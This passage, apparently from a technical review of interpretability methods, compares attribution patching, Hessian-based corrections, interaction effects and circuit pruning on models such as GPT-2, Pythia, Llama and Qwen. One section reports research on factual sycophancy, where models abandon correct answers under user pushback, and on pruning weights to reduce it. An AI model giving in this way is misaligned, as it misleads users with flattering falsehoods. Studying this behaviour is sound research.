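The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence of these numbers, but the score is now ten times higher, so the unit is more likely to rank high enough for someone to patch it.

In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three most important neurons that attribution patching had missed. For two of them, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effects, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of the direct ones. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

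Such near-exact cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts, so averaging over many prompt pairs removes much of GradDrop's benefit. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single prompt pair. For averages over many pairs, they recommend the softmax fix alone for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons.

### How many runs it takes to find the important units

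Kramár and colleagues compared methods by how much computation each needs to find and confirm the units with the largest effects. They first estimated every unit's effect, then patched units from the largest estimated effect down until they had found the true top units. Among the gradient-free alternatives, one patched units in random order, another patched random subsets, and others patched whole blocks and then searched the most promising ones.

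On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching clearly beat all the alternatives, and AtP* usually did even better. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated snippets of text. Nanda had argued that the linear estimate works because well-matched prompts make the patch a small change, but this result suggests that the estimate depends less on well-matched prompts than his explanation would imply.

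AtP* can still miss units, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check. They patch random subsets of the unverified units, then compare the average effect of the subsets that include a given unit with that of the subsets that don't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect that AtP* missed. The check assumes that the effect of patching several units together is roughly the sum of their individual effects.

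All these tests concern rank. They don't measure how close the estimates come to the true sizes of the effects.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

One way to get the size right is to follow the slope as it changes. If a unit's activation moves in a straight line from $a$ to $a+\delta$, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\cdot\delta \;dt$$

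The true effect is the average gradient along the line times the change. Attribution patching uses only the gradient at $t=0$. In the attention example, it estimates a change in weight of −0.09, while the true change is −0.98. Averaging the gradient over five evenly spaced scores, starting from the clean one, gives −0.97. The general technique is called integrated gradients.

Moving one unit at a time in this way takes more computation than patching it directly. Each point on the line requires a forward and a backward pass for each unit, while patching the unit takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. EAP-IG, the averaged-gradient version of edge attribution patching, instead moves the whole model from one prompt to the other. It can then score every edge in a few passes, but the scores don't measure the effect of changing one edge alone.

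In the two-gate network, if gate $a$ closes while $b$ stays at 1, the slope of the loss with respect to $a$ averages −1/4, so the estimated effect is 1/4, which is correct. If both gates close together, the slope averages −1/2 and each unit scores 1/2, because each score includes half of the interaction between the two units. Zhang and Wang note that scores from the joint path include interactions between components, so they are not the isolated effects that activation patching measures.

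A straight path can also spend most of its points where the slope is almost zero. EAP-GP instead uses a path that adapts to the model, following the difference between the gradients on the clean and corrupted inputs to avoid flat regions. This needs no second derivatives, but like EAP-IG, it changes many units at once.

### Changing the backward pass

Other methods still use a single gradient but change the backpropagation rules where the true slope is misleading. The simplest change is to treat the vector's length as a constant when backpropagating through layer normalisation. In the earlier example, a residual stream of (1, 0) became (0, 1), and the metric, the first coordinate after rescaling to length 1, fell from 1 to 0, although the gradient predicted no change. With the length held constant, the slope is (1, 0) and the change is (−1, 1), so the estimate is −1, which is exact because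 both vectors have the same length. Kramár and colleagues expect this to also help when patching the residual stream of real models, where lengths are often similar, but they did not test it in their main experiments.

RelP (relevance patching) replaces gradients with propagation coefficients. In methods of this kind, the coefficient is often a function's output divided by its input. If a saturated function gives 1 for an input of 5, its slope there is near zero, but the coefficient is 0.2, so the unit still gets credit.

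*GIM* (2025) addresses self-repair inside a single attention head. Suppose two positions hold the same information and each gets half of the attention. If one position's attention score falls, softmax shifts attention to the other, and the head's output stays the same. The slope of the output with respect to either score is therefore zero, and patching either key alone has no effect. GIM changes the backward pass through softmax to leave out this compensation, so both keys get credit.

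GIM also halves gradients where the model multiplies two activations. In the product of 2 and 3, each factor times its gradient gives 6, so the two scores add up to 12 although the product is 6. Halving both gradients gives each factor a score of 3. The implementation in PyHealth, an open-source library, does this at both multiplications inside attention. Values pass through one of them, so their gradients are halved, while queries and keys pass through both, so their gradients are reduced to a quarter.

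On Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, GIM produced more faithful circuits than existing methods. But when Zhang and Wang compared its scores with activation patching, GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, it raised the error for the most important heads from 18% to 55%. These results need not conflict, because GIM gives credit to units that activation patching undervalues, and this counts as error when activation patching is the reference. The error also depends on which heads are tested. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M that covered heads in general, GIM lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6%, and AtP* lowered it to 2.9%.

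### Adding half of δᵀHδ

Zhang and Wang keep activation patching as the target and add the next term of the Taylor series. They write the error of the first-order estimate $\hat\Delta$ as

$$E = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6}$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the metric with respect to the patched unit's activation, and $L_3$ bounds how fast the Hessian can change along the line from the old activation to the new one. Adding $\tfrac12\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$ to the estimate leaves only the cubic remainder $\Phi$. We can compute $H\delta$ with a Hessian-vector product.

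The same term gives a warning sign, which they call the reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

Curvature hardly changes the estimate when the score is near 0, but when the score is near 1, the omitted curvature is as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign.

One example is a head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small that detects repeated names. Its measured effect of 0.765 ranked 7th among 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. This recovered only 0.230 of the missing 0.591, and the remaining 0.361 was larger than the quadratic term that is supposed to dominate the error. The head's reliability score was 1.32, above the suggested warning threshold of 0.3.

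In a test on Pythia-410M, flagging every head and neuron with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it also flagged 40% of all the units, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

In the attention example, an estimate with a single correction can be too small or too large. The slope and curvature at the clean score give an estimated change in weight of −0.50, which is much better than −0.09 but still only about half of the true change. If the patch lowers the score further, to −15, the true change is −0.99 but the corrected estimate is −2.06, which is impossible for a weight that started at 0.99. The estimate overshoots because the quadratic term grows with the square of the change in score.

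Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and uses the slope and curvature at the start of each:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left(g_k\cdot\delta + \frac{\delta^{\mathsf T}H_k\,\delta}{2K}\right)$$

Here $g_k$ and $H_k$ are the gradient and the Hessian at $a + k\delta/K$, where each step starts. Each step's remainder is at most $1/K^3$ of the original bound. There are $K$ steps, so the bound on the total shrinks by a factor of $K^2$. Five steps give −0.99 for the first attention patch and −1.43, which is still too much, for the larger one.

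### The accuracy of the correction

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, using the log-probability of the correct next token as the metric. They corrupted the prompts by swapping names for indirect object identification and by replacing one early token with a random one for the other tasks. For each prompt, they took the five heads with the largest measured effects, averaged the absolute errors of the estimates, and divided that average by the range of the measured effects.

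| Model and task | First-order | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | |
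| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | |

On indirect object identification, five steps removed more than four fifths of the first-order estimate's error in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, a single step made the error more than twice as large, which Zhang and Wang attribute to patches too large for a single Taylor expansion, as in the attention example. Five steps brought that model's error slightly below that of the first-order estimate.

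On factual questions, the correction hardly helped. Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, and on a smooth path, 35 points should leave almost no error. But in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. Neither the theory nor the choice of method explains this much error, so the remaining error probably has another source, such as a mismatch between the patch the methods estimate and the one Zhang and Wang measured.

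The effects of typical heads are much easier to estimate than those of the five most important ones. The median error over all heads was 5.1% in GPT-2 small and 4.1% in Pythia-410M, and one step lowered these to 1.3% and 1.1%. For the whole residual stream in Pythia-410M, the error was 45.4%, which fits Nanda's finding that first-order estimates are bad for such large patches. One step lowered it to 13.6%.

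### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network after the patched unit, not from the unit's own nonlinearity. They tried to predict a neuron's error from the curvature $f''$ of its activation function alone, but the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with $\tfrac12 f''(z)\,\delta^2$ produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

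This shows that $f''$ alone is useless for correcting the estimate, but the broader conclusion doesn't follow for neurons. If a neuron has the input $z$ and the output $y = f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{dM}{dy}\,f''(z) + \frac{d^2M}{dy^2}\,f'(z)^2$$

The first term comes from the neuron's own nonlinearity and the second from everything after it. The local estimate that Zhang and Wang tested leaves out the factor $dM/dy$, which measures how much the metric depends on this neuron and in which direction. Because that factor differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron, leaving it out could destroy the correlation even if the first term caused most of the error.

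In Pythia-410M, first-order scores had a median error of 35.2% when neurons were patched before the activation function and 4.3% when they were patched after it. The network after the neuron is the same in both cases, so most of the error for neurons seems to come from the activation function. Scoring the neuron's output avoids that error without second derivatives. One step of the curvature correction reduced the first figure to 11.7% and the second only to 4.0%.

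Attention heads have no activation function directly after their output, so for them the curvature must come from later parts of the model. The softmax fix in AtP* recomputes the nonlinear step exactly, so it also differs from a correction based on $f''$.

### What the correction costs

Zhang and Wang advertise the correction as taking only one additional backward pass. Their text supports two readings of what that pass covers.

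An appendix to the paper describes computing a single batched product for all the units and extracting each unit's correction from it. On this reading, the correction takes as little computation as the paper claims. But, as the two-gate network showed, this method also adds half of each unit's interactions with the other units to that unit's score.

The paper's theory uses the isolated term $\tfrac12\delta_i^{\mathsf T}H_{ii}\delta_i$, which excludes interactions between units. The main experiments count backward passes per head per prompt, and the circuit tests use what the paper calls exact isolated-edge scores. Computing the isolated terms takes a separate Hessian-vector product for each head, or 1,024 per prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, far more computation than patching every head.

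The reported speed and accuracy probably come from two different calculations. The run times fit the batched reading. For all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and 100 examples, the one-step correction took 5.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 for plain edge attribution patching. Isolated terms would have required more than three million products. The accuracy fits the isolated reading better. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, a follow-up to the original paper, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) compared each head's own curvature with the combined size of its interactions (the square root of the sum of their squares). With all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B included, the interactions were 77 times as large as the head's own curvature for the median head. If other models are similar, the interactions in a batched product would be far larger than the correction, and the product could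 hardly have cut the median error of GPT-2's heads from 5.1% to 1.3%.

Random probing estimates the curvature by averaging out the interactions. In the same measurement, the interactions were 77 times as large as the curvature, so estimating the curvature to within 10% would take about 590,000 Hessian-vector products, compared with 1,152 forward passes to measure every head.

Zhang and colleagues also timed isolated corrections on single layers of Gemma-2-9B, which have 14,336 neurons each. Correcting 256 neurons took about 19 seconds with one step and 169 seconds with five. Patching all 14,336 neurons took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task, and left no error. On the heads of Qwen3-8B, one product took as long as about 15 exact measurements.

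The original paper compares the compute time of its one-step correction mainly with that of integrated gradients, which it calls infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B because it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. That estimate assumes ten forward and backward passes for every head. Plain activation patching needs only one forward pass per head, and a backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, so patching would take about one thirtieth as long, or 20 GPU-hours. The one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours.

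Zhang and Wang also propose correcting only the heads with high reliability scores. On GPT-2 small, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the reliability score contains $\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$, so computing it already gives the one-step correction. Selecting heads this way can save computation only if a faster method approximates the score or if the selected heads then receive the multi-step correction.

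### The gradient at the midpoint

A single first derivative can remove the quadratic error too, if one takes it halfway between the old activation and the new one:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M\!\left(a + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)\cdot\delta$$

For a quadratic function, the slope at the midpoint equals the average slope, so the estimate is exact. In the two-gate network, with $b$ held at 1, the slope for $a$ at $a = 1/2$ is −1/4, which gives the correct value of 1/4. In general, the error is at most $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/24$, a quarter of the bound for the one-step Hessian correction. The estimate can still be far off for large patches. In the attention example, the sigmoid is steepest at the midpoint, so the estimated change is −2.30 instead of −0.98.

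Each unit has its own midpoint, which takes a separate forward and backward pass, so estimating isolated effects this way also takes more computation than patching. The midpoint is more useful for directions within one state, because one gradient covers them all. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses it to analyse methods that learn which direction of a model's internal state carries a concept. If the change $\delta$ is split into perpendicular parts, the products of the gradient with each part add up to its product with $\delta$, so to first order the effects of the parts add up to the effect of patching the entire state.

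Patching one part of a state often changes the output more than patching the whole state, because the other parts can offset its effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, patching one learned direction changed the answer about three times as much as replacing the entire final state. The remaining directions must have pushed the answer back by about twice the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most such excesses came from training objectives that reward a larger effect, so they are not evidence that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly. A high first-order score for one part of a state is ambiguous in the same way, even when the estimate is accurate.

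### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues' follow-up drops the Hessian from its main method. They noticed that the errors of attribution patching follow patterns, so they can measure the effects of a few units exactly and use the results to correct the scores of the others.

On a single prompt, the estimates for many units err in the same direction. Guided-AP makes 256 exact measurements per layer. It uses 64 of them on a sample of units with estimates of all sizes, then adds the median error to the estimate for every unit it hasn't measured. If five sampled errors were 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, it would add 0.02, whereas the mean, 0.096, would mostly reflect one unusual unit. The other 192 measurements go to the units with the largest estimates.

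The main baseline uses the same amount of time to measure only the units with the largest estimates. The table gives the total absolute error for Gemma-2-9B's neurons as a share of their total absolute effects. In the agreement task, the model must match a verb to a singular or plural subject.

| Method | Indirect object | Facts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% |
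| Measuring the largest estimates | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% |
| AtP*, then measuring the largest | 1.29% | 1.72% | 0.90% |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% |

Guided-AP had the lowest error on all three tasks and took only one to three seconds per layer. In Qwen3-32B, measuring 1% of a layer's neurons reduced the error by 14% to 18% compared with the strategy of measuring the largest. But the first-order estimates were already good. In Gemma-2-9B, their error for neurons was below 2%, and both strategies found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects.

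The sample of units used to compute the median error has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues computed it from the units with the largest estimates, the correction nearly doubled the error on two of the three tasks in Gemma-2-9B.

The error in a unit's estimate also tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so measurements on some prompts can correct the estimate of its average effect on others. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 measurements on 50 prompts and added each attention head's average error to its average estimate. On factual questions, this cut the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, without any measurements on the new prompts. On indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to untypical recorded errors, because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where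 the estimates were large. Where the correction helps, they project that it saves more computation than it uses after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For analyses with fewer prompts, it is better to measure more units directly.

### Parameter decomposition

Researchers who decompose a network's weights have also moved away from gradient scores. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025. It splits the weights into components that add up to the original network. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate which components matter, runs the network with only the top-scoring ones, and trains the components so that the output matches the original network's.

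An error in the scores does more harm here than in a ranking that someone checks afterwards. If a component matters but its gradient is near zero, the method leaves it out, and training then changes the other components to make up for its absence. The method's successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, replaces gradient attributions with small networks trained to predict how far each component can be removed on a given input. It tests these predictions during training by removing components by random amounts. It was also designed to need less computation and be less sensitive to its settings.

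## What happens when many units are removed together

Pruning deletes thousands of units, and a circuit test replaces everything outside the circuit in one run. The scores that decide which units go mostly predict the removal of one unit at a time. To predict the effect of removing a whole set $A$, a first-order method adds its scores up:

$$\Delta M \approx \sum_{i\in A} g_i\,\delta_i$$

Each unit contributes the same amount to this sum regardless of which other units are in the set, so the best set of any size is the units with the best individual scores. This makes selection trivial, but also wrong wherever units interact.

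### A pair that works together and a pair with a backup

Suppose two units have gates $a$ and $b$, both starting at 1. If the metric is $ab$, the behaviour needs both units. If it is $\min(1, a+b)$, either unit is enough, and the other is a backup. Both metrics equal 1 before any unit is removed.

| Metric | Removing one | Removing both | First-order sum for both | Gradient and full Hessian for both |
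|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| $\min(1, a+b)$ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

For the metric $ab$ at $a = b = 1$, both slopes are 1, so the first-order sum counts the same loss twice. Including the cross term $h_{ab} = 1$ corrects this exactly, because the metric is quadratic.

The Hessian doesn't help with the backup. At $a = b = 1$ the sum $a+b$ is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change to either gate leaves the metric at exactly 1. Both slopes, all four entries of the Hessian and every higher derivative are therefore zero, and a Taylor series of any length predicts that removing both units won't change the metric. The metric starts to fall only when $a+b$ drops below 1, and derivatives at the starting point contain no information about that region. Exact ablation of one unit at a time doesn't help either, because removing either unit alone leaves the metric unchanged.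 All these methods give both units a score of zero, so pruning based on the scores deletes both.

The problem reverses when we start from the corrupted run, where both gates are 0. The slopes of $\min(1, a+b)$ are then 1, so both units score highly, but the slopes of $ab$ are 0, so a first-order method misses two units that only have an effect together.

If $D$ is the drop in the metric after a removal, the interaction between the two units is $D_{ab} - D_a - D_b$. It is −1 for $ab$ and +1 for the backup pair. For a smooth metric, calculus gives the same quantity as an average of second derivatives:

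$$D_{ab} - D_a - D_b = -\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial a\,\partial b}\;da\,db$$

If we slightly round off the corner in $\min(1, a+b)$, the mixed second derivative averages close to −1 over the square, even though it is zero at $(1,1)$. Curvature causes the interaction in both cases, but for the backup pair all of the curvature lies away from the point where we compute the Hessian.

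### Interactions among GPT-2's heads

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the effect of patching a set of units' activations is the sum of the single effects plus one interaction for every subset of two or more units. The 26 heads that researchers identified by hand in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification form 325 pairs and more than 67 million subsets in all, and a full Hessian covers only the pairs.

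They also prove a similar integral formula for the interaction between one unit and everything that bypasses it. The interaction is a product of two changes, weighted by the average curvature, so it shrinks quickly as the two prompts become more similar. The effect of patching a unit into the corrupted run differs from the effect of patching it into the clean run by exactly this interaction. In GPT-2 small, the rankings of heads by these two effects had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On indirect object identification, where the prompts were less similar, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

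The effect of removing several attention heads from GPT-2 small together is far from the sum of their individual effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with those from prompts in which no name repeats, and measured how much the logit difference dropped over 1,000 prompt pairs.

| Heads replaced | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 outside it | 1.44 |
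| All 144 | 3.68 |

Adding the effect of replacing the circuit to the effect of replacing the other 118 heads gives 6.19, which is 2.5 more than the effect of replacing every head at once. Replacing every head does less damage than replacing the circuit alone, because the other heads help when the circuit is intact but push the output towards the wrong name when it isn't. These are exact measurements, so even perfect estimates of each group's effect would leave this error in the predicted total.

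Both of the toy cases occur in this circuit. The S-inhibition heads, which stop the model from repeating the subject's name, depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of these earlier heads interact negatively, as in $ab$. Removing one backup head, head 2 in layer 10, lowers the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model, but by 0.31 once the main name-copying heads are gone. Another backup head hurts the task in the intact model but helps once those name-copying heads are gone. However, three heads that researchers had labelled as backups had about the same effect with or without the name-copying heads, so the label alone doesn't show that a head interacts.

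*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured all 45 pairs among ten heads on the same task. Three heads that had almost no measured effect when patched singly contributed substantially in pairs. One of them, head 9 in layer 9, is a main name-copying head. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' measurements, restoring it alone in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.58, the most of any head, but corrupting it alone in a clean run lowers it by only 0.29.

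### A thousand weights at once

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, apply the first-order sum to a current model and derive what it leaves out. They wanted to find the weights behind factual sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up a correct answer because the user disagrees. Let $L$ be the average loss on responses in which the model gave in. The first-order effect of zeroing a weight $w$ is

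$$S(w) = -w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

and a high value means that the sycophantic response should become less likely. Zeroing a set $A$ changes each weight in it by $-w$ and leaves the others alone, so

$$\Delta L = \sum_{w\in A} S(w) + \tfrac12\sum_{w\in A} w^2 h_{ww} + \tfrac12\sum_{\substack{w,v\in A\\ w\neq v}} w\,v\,h_{wv} + \text{higher-order terms}$$

At first order, the effect of removing several units together equals the sum of their individual scores. The second-order estimate adds curvature terms, including one for each pair of weights, so a set of 1,000 weights has 499,500 pairwise terms.

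Shapira and colleagues explain that these terms aren't necessarily small, even though the set is a tiny part of the model. If the Hessian is a constant $\lambda$ along its diagonal and zero elsewhere, the curvature is $\lambda$ in every direction, including directions that involve few weights. Curvature can also be concentrated on the weights that the method selects.

For a set already chosen, computing the whole second-order term, $\tfrac12\delta_A^{\mathsf T}(H\delta_A)$, takes only one Hessian-vector product. Here $\delta_A$ holds the changes for the set and zeros elsewhere. Zhang and Wang write that measuring the cross terms between $n$ components would take on the order of $n^2$ products, but $n$ are enough when each component has one gate, as for Llama's heads. Checking one set is fast, but comparing all the possible sets is slow because there are enormously many of them.

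Shapira and colleagues scored every weight in the intact model on 512 sycophantic responses, without computing the curvature terms. To protect other abilities, they also averaged the absolute first-order effect over 512 ordinary responses and exempted the most important 0.005% of weights in each matrix. They then zeroed the 1,000 highest-ranked remaining weights, about one in ten million of those eligible, all at once and without rescoring. As a control, they zeroed 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices.

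| Share of answers that gave in to the user | Original | Chosen weights zeroed | Random weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, new questions | 57.4% | 37.5% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pushback after the answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, new questions | 51.3% | 29.4% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pushback after the answer | 38.1% | 14.8% | 37.9% |

Scores on general tests mostly stayed within a few points of the original models' scores. On MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, Llama went from 57.0% to 57.7% and Qwen from 67.9% to 64.3%. But the pruned models also became worse at accepting good corrections. When a reliable source gave Llama the right answer to a question it had got wrong, the answer's log-odds rose by 2.86 after pruning, compared with 6.14 before. The examples used to protect other abilities included no such corrections.

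Adding first-order scores was therefore good enough to find a set of weights with a large joint effect, and the random control rules out the number and size of the weights as the explanation. The result doesn't show how well the sum predicted the size of that effect, or whether a different thousand weights would have worked better. In Le Cun and colleagues' digit network, the predictions held until about 800 parameters, or 30% of the network, had been deleted. The fraction here is far smaller, but weights selected because they all support one behaviour may interact more than weights deleted for being useless.

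### Reranking by measured pairs

Chen and colleagues keep the first-order score and also measure the few interactions most likely to change the selection. Their units are the features of a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to substitute for a model's feed-forward layers. The transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B has 524,288 features. Having language models describe a feature and test the description costs about 2.4 cents per feature, so they select the features that matter for a task and interpret only those.

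Their first-order score, Feature Attribution Patching, is attribution patching for a feature that writes to several layers. At token position $t$, let $\Delta a_f(t)$ be feature $f$'s activation on the clean prompt minus its activation on the corrupted one. The feature adds its activation times a fixed vector $W_f^{(s)}$ to the residual stream at each later site $s$. The score multiplies each change by the metric's slope at that site and adds up the results:

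$$S(f,t) = \sum_s \big(\Delta a_f(t)\,W_f^{(s)}\big)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_{h_s(t)}M$$

Here $h_s(t)$ is the residual stream at site $s$. An occurrence is one feature at one position. For each prompt, the method keeps the $K$ occurrences with the largest absolute scores.

Chen and colleagues avoid the Hessian because its size grows quadratically, and over the whole dictionary it would have 275 billion entries. But only about 4,188 occurrences are active on a typical prompt, and a Hessian over those has 17.5 million entries, which fits easily in memory. Computation time is the larger obstacle, because filling in the matrix would take about 4,188 Hessian-vector products for every prompt.

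The reranking, FAP-Synergy, divides the candidates into a core of clear selections and a boundary of features near the cutoff. For each boundary feature $b$, it samples eight core features $c$ and measures

$$\mathrm{Syn}(b,c) = R(\{b,c\}) - R(\{b\}) - R(\{c\})$$

where $R$ is how much of the metric returns when one restores the features in the brackets. It takes the median over the eight partners, divides it by their median individual effect, sets negative values to zero, multiplies by 3 and adds the result to the feature's standardised first-order score.

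FAP-Synergy sets negative interactions to zero, so only positive ones raise a unit's score. In the $ab$ case, restoring either unit alone does nothing and restoring both returns 1, so the interaction is +1. In the backup case, restoring either unit or both returns 1, so the interaction is −1 and is set to zero. FAP-Synergy therefore rescues features that work together, but it can still select both of two redundant features. In one example from Llama-3.2-1B, it rescued a feature that responds to tokens starting with "J". That feature interacted positively (+0.156) with a detector of given names and negatively (−0.375) with a detector of the name "Jacob".

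Chen and colleagues tested the selections on 2,000 prompts for indirect object identification. The table gives the divergence between the full Llama-3.2-1B and the same model restricted to the selected features, with the standard deviation across prompts. The last column ranks features by their exact effects, measured one at a time.

| Occurrences kept | First-order | Reranked by pairs | Measured one at a time |
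|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.33 ± 0.60 | 1.22 ± 0.56 | 1.26 ± 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.13 ± 0.53 | 1.12 ± 0.52 | 1.24 ± 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.85 ± 0.42 | 0.85 ± 0.42 | 1.22 ± 0.63 |

At 50 occurrences, reranking lowered the divergence by 0.11, to 1.22. First-order selection needed 75 occurrences to reach the same value. The 0.11 drop is less than a fifth of the spread between prompts, so it is a poor guide to the effect on any single prompt, but an average difference of that size across 2,000 prompts is very unlikely to be chance. The gain nearly vanished by 100 occurrences, where the best of 30 reranking settings that Chen and colleagues tried lowered the divergence by about 0.001. Gemma-2-2B showed the same pattern, with a drop from 0.91 to 0.82 at 50 occurrences and no difference at 200.

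The reranked 50 occurrences restored only 30% of Llama's logit difference, compared with 27% for the first-order selection. Measuring a few pairs at the boundary therefore recovers little of the logit difference that a small set fails to restore.

Ranking occurrences by the exact effect of removing each one alone worked well at first, but the results hardly improved as the set grew. Only about 255 of Llama's active feature occurrences had any measurable effect when removed alone, which Chen and colleagues attribute to redundancy and compensation between features. They argue that the ranking becomes random once those run out. That can't be the whole explanation, because the divergence had almost stopped falling between 50 and 100 occurrences, before the 255 were used up. First-order scores kept finding useful features after exact ablation stopped doing so. They took about 24 hours to compute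 for the 2,000 prompts, compared with 200 hours for exact ablation.

### Searching for the set itself

Other researchers don't try to improve the individual scores. They treat the choice of units as an optimisation problem over whole sets.

The simplest approach is to remove a little, rescore and repeat. In the backup example, once $a$ is gone the metric is $\min(1, b)$, and closing $b$ now lowers it by the same amount, so rescoring saves the second unit. Skeletonization and Optimal Brain Surgeon both work this way, and ACDC tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place. Optimal Brain Surgeon can also adjust the surviving weights, which is how it kept the XOR network working, but a circuit search can't do this because it must leave the model unchanged. Greedy removal never reverses a deletion, so the result depends on the order of removal.

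Bhaskar and colleagues' edge pruning changes all the gates together. If $y_j$ is the clean output of part $j$, $\tilde y_j$ its corrupted output and $z_{ji}$ the gate on the edge from $j$ to $i$, part $i$ computes

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i}\big[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big]\Big)$$

The method trains the gates to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty raises the share of closed edges towards a target. During training, each gate's value is random and is often exactly 0 or 1. At the end, the method rounds every gate to open or closed.

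The backup example shows why random gates help. Suppose that each gate is simply open or closed, and that $a$ is open with probability $p$ and $b$ with probability $q$. The metric is 1 unless both are closed, so its average is

$$1 - (1-p)(1-q) = p + q - pq$$

The slope with respect to $p$ is $1-q$. It is zero while $b$ is certain to be present, but $a$ gains value once the penalty makes $b$ less likely to be present. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per open gate, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, keeping both units scores $1-2\lambda$, keeping neither scores 0, and keeping exactly one scores $1-\lambda$, the best possible score. Edge pruning can find the interaction with first derivatives alone because it takes them at many settings of the gates, not only in the intact model.

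In the earlier comparison on indirect object identification with 30 sentence patterns, edge pruning's lead over edge attribution patching grew with more data, so noise from too few examples can't explain the first-order method's poor result. ACDC needed 2.65 times as many edges as edge pruning for an equally faithful circuit.

The advantage was smaller on easier tasks. When the task used a single sentence pattern, or only required the model to choose between "he" and "she", the methods were about equally faithful unless very few edges remained. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that local and first-order approximations are adequate for such tasks.

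Edge pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that the compiler Tracr had produced from written code. This is a weaker test of interactions than it seems, because Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction between any unit and its bypass in 99 of the 129 compiled programs they checked. The interactions are missing because the compiler stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream.

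Training gates takes a lot of memory, since every part of the model receives its own mixture of earlier outputs. The search in CodeLlama-13B used 32 high-end GPUs. Bhaskar and colleagues propose narrowing the search first with a fast method such as edge attribution patching. They also warn that a circuit can match the model's output perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes it.

### Pruning first and searching afterwards

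Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tried that combination in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They discarded only the edges with very low first-order scores, then trained gates on the remaining edges. All three methods in the table removed about 94% of GPT-2 small's edges on the indirect object identification task.

| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Divergence | Time |
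|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.698 | 3.13 | | 4 s |
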